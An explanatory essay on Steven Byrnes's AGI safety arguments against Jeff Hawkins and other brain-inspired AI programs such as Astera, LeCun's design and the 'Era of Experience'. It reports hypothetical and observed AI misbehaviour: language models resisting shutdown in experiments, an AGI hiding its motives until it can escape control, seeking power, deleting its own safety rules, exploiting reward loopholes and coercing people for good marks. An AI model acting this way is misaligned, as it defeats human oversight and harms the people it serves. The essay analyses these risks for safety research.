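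Hawkins feared self-replication, and he wanted society to regulate it and never build a self-replicating system. He thought nobody would build a factory that could make new factories, including the whole supply chain, in the next 100 years. This is some reassurance about robots, but copying a program doesn't take a factory. If Byrnes is right that many goals give a machine a reason to copy itself, a ban on deliberately building self-replicating systems wouldn't be enough.

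Hawkins's position has hardly changed since the book, in which he already accepted that machines would need goals and safety features. After ChatGPT's release, he still told Sima that "AI will not turn on us". He doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly, either on Numenta's forum or in these interviews.

### The machines Hawkins wants

Byrnes doubts that people will settle for a slice of cortex that answers questions, and Hawkins certainly wants more than that. Hawkins told Fridman that humans will never build a habitat on Mars, but that 1,000 or 10,000 robot engineers might. He also wants intelligent machines to travel through the galaxy and carry human knowledge after humanity is gone. Daniel Faggella interviewed him about this hope for The Trajectory, a series on what kinds of intelligence should steer the future after humans. Hawkins's current research program has more immediate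 aims, but *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes it as a platform for robotics as well as AI applications.

A machine light-years from Earth can't wait for a person to give it each goal. Hawkins can reply that engineers will attach suitable goals to the map, which is consistent with what he has said about maps. But then the machine's safety depends on those goals, and the map's lack of goals doesn't make the machine safe. Byrnes thinks AGIs will invent new sciences, or design and build factories, only if they want to, because such work takes trial and error and long-range planning.

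### Why Byrnes cooled on tool AI

In about 2019, Byrnes spent a month or two enamored with "tool AI", an idea very close to the cortex in a dish, and wrote several posts exploring it. A tool AI would answer questions and have no aims. It would learn only by predicting parts of its data from other parts, with no reward.

By 2021 Byrnes was less enthusiastic about the design, which he now believed offered weaker safety guarantees than he had first thought. A LessWrong reader who suggested the same design thought the system might eventually develop an inner process with its own goals. Byrnes also thought people would insist on having robots and a world without work. He didn't think anyone could persuade them all to stop at tool AI without conclusive proof that AI with its own goals would cause a catastrophe.

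More importantly, Byrnes had stopped believing that tool AI could be very competent. He thinks people have each thought partly because they expect it to be more rewarding than the alternatives. In his view, the cortex contains many small models that compete with one another, and a model gains influence when its predictions come true and when it leads to reward. Without reward, only the accuracy of predictions would matter, and accuracy can't select among predictions that make themselves true. "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the cortex acts on it. So does a prediction about one's own thinking, such as "when I face this kind of problem, I will try this kind of thought".

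Suppose a machine is stuck on a proof and can either work through small cases or reread the question. It does whichever it predicts it will do, so both predictions are always right, and training it to predict accurately would not favor either habit. But if working through small cases leads to a solution in, say, 30 attempts out of 100, and rereading in only 2, rewarding solutions would favor working through small cases.

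A tool AI could learn to predict which approach to a proof will succeed, since that is a fact about the world like any other. But to use the prediction, it would need a rule for choosing the approach most likely to lead to a solution. With that rule, it would be planning toward a goal, even if only the goal of finishing the proof.

Byrnes thinks a system without reward could give answers that jump to mind, as the early language model GPT-3 did, but would struggle to break a hard problem into parts, brainstorm and give up on dead ends. He makes a similar argument about learning. People get good at mathematics partly by thinking about it all the time, and they work through confusion only if they are motivated to. If he is right, tool AI wouldn't be competent enough to help solve the alignment problem, or to satisfy people who might otherwise build something more capable. He isn't certain, and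 he doesn't want to discourage others from working on tool AI.

### Do good motives come from the neocortex?

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that people are largely "under the control of an ignorant brute, the old brain". He blames it for dictators' desire for wealth, sex and dominance, and for racism and xenophobia. He credits intelligence with letting people imagine a better future and work toward it. This suggests that a machine with only a neocortex would have the noble aims without the ugly ones. But if the neocortex is like a map, as Hawkins also argues, it shouldn't have noble aims either.

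Byrnes asks which steps in an algorithm would produce goals. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by planning and learning from reward. If its programmers always set the reward to zero, every plan is worth zero, and MuZero has no basis for choosing between them. Byrnes says it would make random moves forever and would not start trying to improve the lives of the ghosts in Pac-Man. He wants anyone who believes Hawkins's account to explain why the neocortex would use its intelligence to imagine a better future rather than a worse one. The example is convincing for machines that get their aims from reward. Someone could still believe the neocortex has another source of aims, but Hawkins hasn't said what it would be.

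Experiments on rodents also count against Hawkins's division. The rodent hypothalamus, which is part of what Hawkins calls the old brain, has small groups of cells that are central to aggression, and others that are central to nurturing the young and to longing for a companion's touch after a long period alone. Byrnes expects the same to be true of humans, though he doesn't put much weight on the comparison.

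Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from facts alone. A model of the world contains only facts, however complete it is, so on this view it cannot determine what a machine should do. This is his least decisive argument because, as he acknowledges, some philosophers reject the principle. But even if the principle is false, that is not enough to support Hawkins, since a machine might work out what is right and not care. Byrnes makes a related point when he cites high-functioning sociopaths as proof that people can be competent without being kind.

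Byrnes suspects that Hawkins has noticed a real difference between desires people are glad to have and desires they wish they didn't have, but has mistaken it for a boundary between parts of the brain.

Hawkins came close to agreeing in the interview with Fridman. He said evolution makes people love one another and care for their children, as the hummingbird in his backyard cares for its young, and he attributed love to the old brain. Fridman thought AI systems should have some capacity for compassion. Hawkins replied that engineers would have to build it into machines that interact with people, because "I don't think it's going to appear on its own."

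Hawkins can still argue that greed and the desire for dominance won't appear on their own, and that engineers can leave them out. Byrnes would like engineers to do so, but he doesn't think this makes a machine safe. Hawkins told Fridman that, for him, the point of life is to acquire knowledge. Byrnes points out that even curiosity, which might seem harmless, could lead a machine to seek power. If it expected people to run out of new and interesting things for it to do, it would have a reason to gain power over its situation, perhaps by sweet-talking them.

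### Do language models support the map argument?

Large language models are the closest thing anyone has built to a cortex without the rest of the brain. In the first and longest stage of their training, they only predict text. Byrnes accepted in 2021 that GPT-3 had learned the grammar and meaning of language, and quite a bit about how the world works. This supports Hawkins's claim that a machine can learn a model of the world without having drives. Byrnes's doubts about how competent such a machine could be also look too strong, now that language models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

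But Hawkins can't easily use this evidence. He told Sima that chatbots know only the statistics of text, and that ChatGPT will always be limited because it can't move about and interact with the world. To cite language models as evidence that intelligence is possible without goals, he would have to accept that they are intelligent, which would mean he is wrong about how much a machine can learn without moving.

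They don't refute Byrnes either, because developers didn't only train the models to predict. They also rewarded them for answers that people liked and for solving problems with checkable answers, then set them to work as agents that choose their own next steps. The models that complete the long tasks were developed this way, so their success doesn't show how far prediction alone could have gone. The move to agents does bear out Byrnes's forecast that people wouldn't be satisfied with a tool. He still holds, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, that recent progress doesn't remove the risk from brain-like AGI, which he expects to have an explicit reward function.

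Language models also show how a map could give rise to behavior that looks like wanting. A model of the world includes people and their goals. A system that predicts what a person would write can produce the words of someone who wants to stay alive, and if it controls a computer, it can act on them. This may partly explain why some language models have tried to avoid shutdown in staged experiments. Those models had also learned from reward, so it is hard to know how much of the behavior came from prediction. Either way, their developers hadn't set out to give them a desire to survive, which is a problem for Hawkins's view that such drives appear only when someone puts them in.

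Hawkins could reply that a machine that learned about the world from coffee cups and houses rather than from human writing would have no such desires to imitate. That might be true of a robot that never dealt with people or their books. But he told Fridman that he wants a machine that can read the internet and talk to him.

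## How do Byrnes, Astera's Obelisk and other brain-inspired programs treat safety?

Byrnes expects someone to work out the cortex's learning algorithm eventually, or to reinvent something like it, and he treats this as a threat to prepare for. He wants researchers to solve the technical alignment problem first, so that they know how to build an AGI that reliably has the motivations its designers intend, but he doesn't want to prevent AGI forever. Safety researchers call this approach "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing safety knowledge before the knowledge that makes AI more capable.

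Byrnes expects that programmers who have the learning algorithm will find a slot in their code for the reward function, try something obvious, switch the machine off when it misbehaves, and try again. He thinks this will work until the machine is capable enough to hide its aims or resist. He wants a body of research on better reward functions to exist by then.

### Why study the hypothalamus rather than the cortex?

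Byrnes places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Research on these parts could show how people come to feel compassion or follow norms, and so what reward function a programmer might give an AI. Research on the cortex would show how to build a more powerful learner, but Byrnes thinks it would hardly help in deciding what goals to give it.

Byrnes's modest argument is that researchers need a science that can predict an adult AGI's goals from its reward function and training environment. Humans could provide real examples to test it on, if anyone knew what human innate drives were. His bolder argument is that engineers could borrow some human social instincts and leave out others, such as envy and the desire for status.

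Those instincts evolved through a search over an enormous number of brains, and that search is too large for engineers to repeat. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. If that is even roughly right, it makes sense to study the instincts that evolution already produced.

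Parts of that solution may be simple. The human brainstem's face detector seems to respond mostly to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. Byrnes thinks a programmer could replace such a detector with an ordinary image classifier, and easily build a machine that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. One reader objected that human compassion fades as creatures become less like us. The reader argued that people farm mammals by the billion and don't worry about microbes, so an AGI with human instincts might care about other AGIs but not about people. Byrnes replied that people like elephants for their faces and the way they move, not because they resemble humans, and that designers could choose what triggered the machine's compassion.

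He was more worried that removing one instinct, such as envy, might damage others, such as compassion. By the end of 2025 his biggest concern was that human social instincts may work well only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power, and an AGI might do neither.

In Byrnes's second plan, designers put desires they like directly into a trained AGI and hope that these survive as it learns. He finds this hard to reconcile with a machine that keeps learning and forming new concepts. He thinks both plans have severe and possibly unsolvable problems, and he compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud.

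These difficulties weaken his claim that cortical research won't help. Whether a planted desire survives depends partly on how the cortex's learning algorithm revises its concepts. In 2022 Byrnes also said there was a small chance that nobody could explain social instincts properly without the details of that algorithm, and that he would probably withhold part of his results in that case. He can still argue that AGI safety researchers should start with the drives, but the drives and the cortex may be harder to study separately than he would like.

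### The dispute with Dileep George

George left Numenta in 2010 to co-found Vicarious, a robotics and AI company, and moved to DeepMind in 2022. Byrnes admires his work, and in 2021 named him as the one author to read on the cortex. Byrnes heard Daniel Faggella interview George on *The Trajectory* while George was at DeepMind, and wrote George an open response.

Byrnes and George both expected AGI to use something like the common algorithm of the cortex, and neither expected it to come from language models. George compared the companies building language models to the successful makers of airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose airplane performed much worse at first. Neither Byrnes nor George was enthusiastic about governments regulating large training runs. Byrnes wanted George to apply his talent to alignment, and to return to the cortex after solving it.

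George hoped that AGI would develop gradually, and that people would notice problems and adapt. He also wanted strong AI to remain a tool and not become humanity's successor. Byrnes couldn't remember him ever discussing what would motivate an AGI, and guessed that George might have expected the answer to become obvious once researchers understood the algorithm. Byrnes thought they already knew enough about the brain to start on the problem, and that learning the fine details of the cortex wouldn't solve it.

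Byrnes had several reasons to doubt that people would adapt in time. One was that some problems remain unsolved long after everyone can see them. Countries agreed in the 1970s to ban biological weapons, for instance, but the Soviet Union ratified the treaty and secretly continued a huge program. Byrnes admitted that he had picked his examples to make the point. They show that nobody should assume people would succeed with AGI, not that they would fail.

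There may also be little time. Byrnes thinks hardly anyone will pay attention to a brain-like system while it is worse than a language model. He guesses that there might be a couple of years, or no time at all, between when the new algorithm outperforms everything else and causes obvious problems and when it can permanently escape human control. He doesn't expect a machine to need 20 years to reach an adult's abilities, because it could read and practice much faster than a person. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then combine what they learned. He guesses that training would take months, and that the world's existing chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed.

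The history of language models is some evidence for George's view, since people had years to study weak versions before capable agents arrived. Byrnes answers that engineers first had to build the chips, software and workforce for large-scale training, and a new algorithm could use all of these immediately. This is plausible, but his estimate also depends on how much computing power the algorithm needs, which nobody knows.

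Early problems might not give much warning of the worst one. People planning a coup often wait until they expect to win, and Byrnes thinks a capable AGI with bad motives would likewise cooperate until it expected to win. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he argued that even if people saw the bad behavior in time, they would still have to know how to correct the motive. He pointed out that researchers have had ruthless learning programs to experiment on for decades. They have usually managed these programs by confining them to a game or simulation and fixing each loophole they find, which isn't possible for a machine acting freely in the world.

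Byrnes questioned whether AGI would remain a tool by asking whether AGIs would eventually found and run almost all companies. Many owners might prefer to stay in charge and ask an AGI for advice, but an owner who let AGIs run businesses could start 100,000 at once and would make far more money. A person who tried to check each decision would slow the AGIs down and lose to a competitor who didn't. Byrnes concluded that calling such AGIs tools would be a stretch, even if they did what their owner wanted.

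George doesn't seem to have published a reply. Byrnes had ended by inviting him to work together on alignment, and they now have the same employer.

### Both men at Astera

Jed McCaleb, a software entrepreneur, founded the Astera Institute with the biologist Seemay Chou. Byrnes had been working on AGI safety with grant funding since March 2021, according to *Who am I?* on his website. McCaleb offered him a place at Astera in 2022.

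Astera also had its own team, Obelisk, trying to build AGI. Astera's web page *AGI Program*, online in May 2025, listed the team's research questions: how an agent keeps adapting to a changing environment, how it works out which actions led to a rare reward, and how higher-level planning arises. The institute called openness a pillar of its philosophy, but promised to "carefully consider the safety implications" before releasing code or publishing results. It also hoped to contribute to safety by finding out whether a particular brain-like design was safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

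*Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) describes how Astera separated its foundation from its technical divisions in February 2026. The divisions would run much like start-ups, under leaders with the authority of a chief executive. Two days later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced that George would lead the AGI division and committed over $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade. George would work closely with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who leads Astera's research on how the brain constructs perception and intelligence.

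The division has kept Obelisk's three questions almost unchanged. Astera's *Neuro-AI* page, which was online in July 2026, adds others about reasoning, world models and how studying the neocortex could help engineers build systems that learn from little data. All of these questions are about making a more capable agent, including the one about rewards, which concerns how an agent learns from a reward and not what anyone should reward. Byrnes would class nearly all of them as work that should wait.

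McCaleb's announcement also stressed open science. He wrote that progress on AGI would come more easily from work distributed across the field than from "locking insights away". Neither the announcement nor the newer research page repeats the promise to consider safety before publishing, though Astera may still have that policy. The policy matters because George's team might find the cortical algorithm and publish it before anyone has solved alignment, which is the outcome Byrnes wants to avoid.

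People at Astera had discussed this sort of danger. Four weeks before the announcement, the physicist Michael Nielsen gave a talk there about the risks of superintelligence, which he published as the essay *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). He argued that any deep understanding of the world can be used for harm as well as good, and found it plausible that people could lose control of a superintelligence. One of his examples was Evo 2, an AI model for biology. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, from its training data. But they released the model openly, so Nielsen thought anyone could almost certainly restore the missing knowledge with further training. An open release of a brain-like AGI would have a similar weakness, because whoever downloaded it could rewrite the reward function.

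Byrnes appears to have worked at Astera but outside its Obelisk program. Astera's *Steve Byrnes*, a short profile, describes his safety research without assigning him to a program. Obelisk's leadership list didn't include him either, but it named only McCaleb and an engineering head, so he could still have been on the team. In September 2026, Byrnes called himself a research fellow at Astera in *Steven Byrnes*, his profile on an AI safety research forum. He was still publishing safety research, including a long post that July on alignment through human-like social drives.

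Byrnes doesn't seem to have commented on George's appointment. Five months after it, he published *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, with a footnote listing groups "trying to build AGI in the maximally terrifying way". The brain-focused ones included Numenta and "my own employer Astera". The piece says that it is bad to make such systems more powerful now, and that the people doing so should find out whether anyone could use them safely. Byrnes does not think disaster is certain. He compares AGI to space travel, which is also terrifying, but which enthusiasts and skeptics can make safer by studying how it goes wrong.

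### Would a brain-like system be easier to understand?

Astera presents brain-inspired research as a possible answer to the safety problem. McCaleb argued that nobody can reliably interpret current AI models' decisions or keep their goals aligned with human values in new situations. He hoped that principles from biology would lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Others have told Byrnes that a brain-like AGI's world model would be easier to interpret than a language model's.

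Byrnes answered this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He called the comparison with language models a red herring, because a system can be easier to understand than a language model and still be too hard to check. Some of what it learns may be hard to put into words, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming. It would also contain far more entries than people could read, as Byrnes had already guessed about a machine built to Hawkins's design.

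Meanwhile the machine would keep learning, so its owners would have to pause it repeatedly to check what had changed. A competitor who let its machine run without pauses would get ahead. AI could help with the number of entries by doing much of the reading, but then people would have to trust that AI. Byrnes favors interpretability research and would use it as part of a plan, but he objects to relying on it alone.

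Even if a brain-like machine did think like a person, it might want something that no person wants, because it could have a copy of the cortical algorithm but a different reward function. Byrnes agrees that the human brain shows how a learner can turn out kind, but he attributes this to the brain's unusual reward function. McCaleb's argument would be stronger if Astera also planned to copy the drives that make people care about one another, but its published research questions don't mention them.

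### The Thousand Brains Project

Numenta's attempt to build on Hawkins's theory became the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit since 2025. Its software, Monty, has learning modules modeled on cortical columns as Hawkins describes them. Monty is much closer to recognizing a coffee cup, Hawkins's example, than to running a company, but Byrnes worries about where such research leads. He thinks the project is working on the part of the brain that researchers should tackle second.

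### LeCun's fixed drives

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who now has his own company, AMI Labs, does have a plan for motivation. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine that uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and picks the actions with the lowest cost. The designers fix one part of the cost, which works like an innate drive. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the fixed part's later values. In the terms of Byrnes's review of Hawkins, the fixed part is the rule in the Judge and the critic is the database.

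Byrnes thinks this plan would fail, because LeCun hasn't shown which fixed costs would make a machine care about people. He also thinks the critic may ignore a cost it has never experienced. If the designers include a large cost for injuring someone, but the machine never injures anyone in training, the critic may give that cost no weight. A machine that understood its own code could then delete the rule before it ever applied, since its learned motivations would give it no reason not to. The designers could try to teach the critic about injuries with simulated examples, but they would have to anticipate the situations that mattered.

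### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

Reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton don't set out to copy the brain, but Byrnes expects their approach to lead to a similar kind of machine. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. Byrnes names their current ventures, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton's Oak Lab, in his footnote.

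In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agreed with that paper that powerful future AI would have more in common with the game-playing program MuZero than with language models. He strongly disagreed that making such AI obey people or care about them was a straightforward problem. He set aside the subtle errors in reasoning about values that worry some AI safety researchers, because he thought the paper's proposal didn't even prevent an AGI from scheming to take over.

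Reinforcement learning and related methods have often produced behavior that nobody intended. Byrnes retells the case of a graduate student who used an evolutionary algorithm to evolve a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to play moves extremely far away, which made its opponent crash when it tried to represent the board, so the program won by default. The student could simply fix the loophole, but Byrnes expects a machine that exploits loopholes in the same way to be far more dangerous when it can make plans in the real world.

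Human feedback is an obvious candidate for a remedy, since people would give low marks to anything they disliked. Byrnes replied that the machine could force people to give it good marks, the same danger he had seen in the reward button. A reader of his response thought AI researchers would find this unconvincing, because the machine would be too weak to force anyone while its values were forming, and people would punish it for trying.

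In 2021, Byrnes didn't know what a robot trained with a "good" button would come to like. He now expects a machine rewarded whenever its supervisor smiles to want the smile rather than to be kind, because the smile is an easier concept to learn than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly. If he is right, punishing early attempts at coercion would teach the machine that coercion doesn't yet work, and it would still want the smile when it became strong enough to try again.
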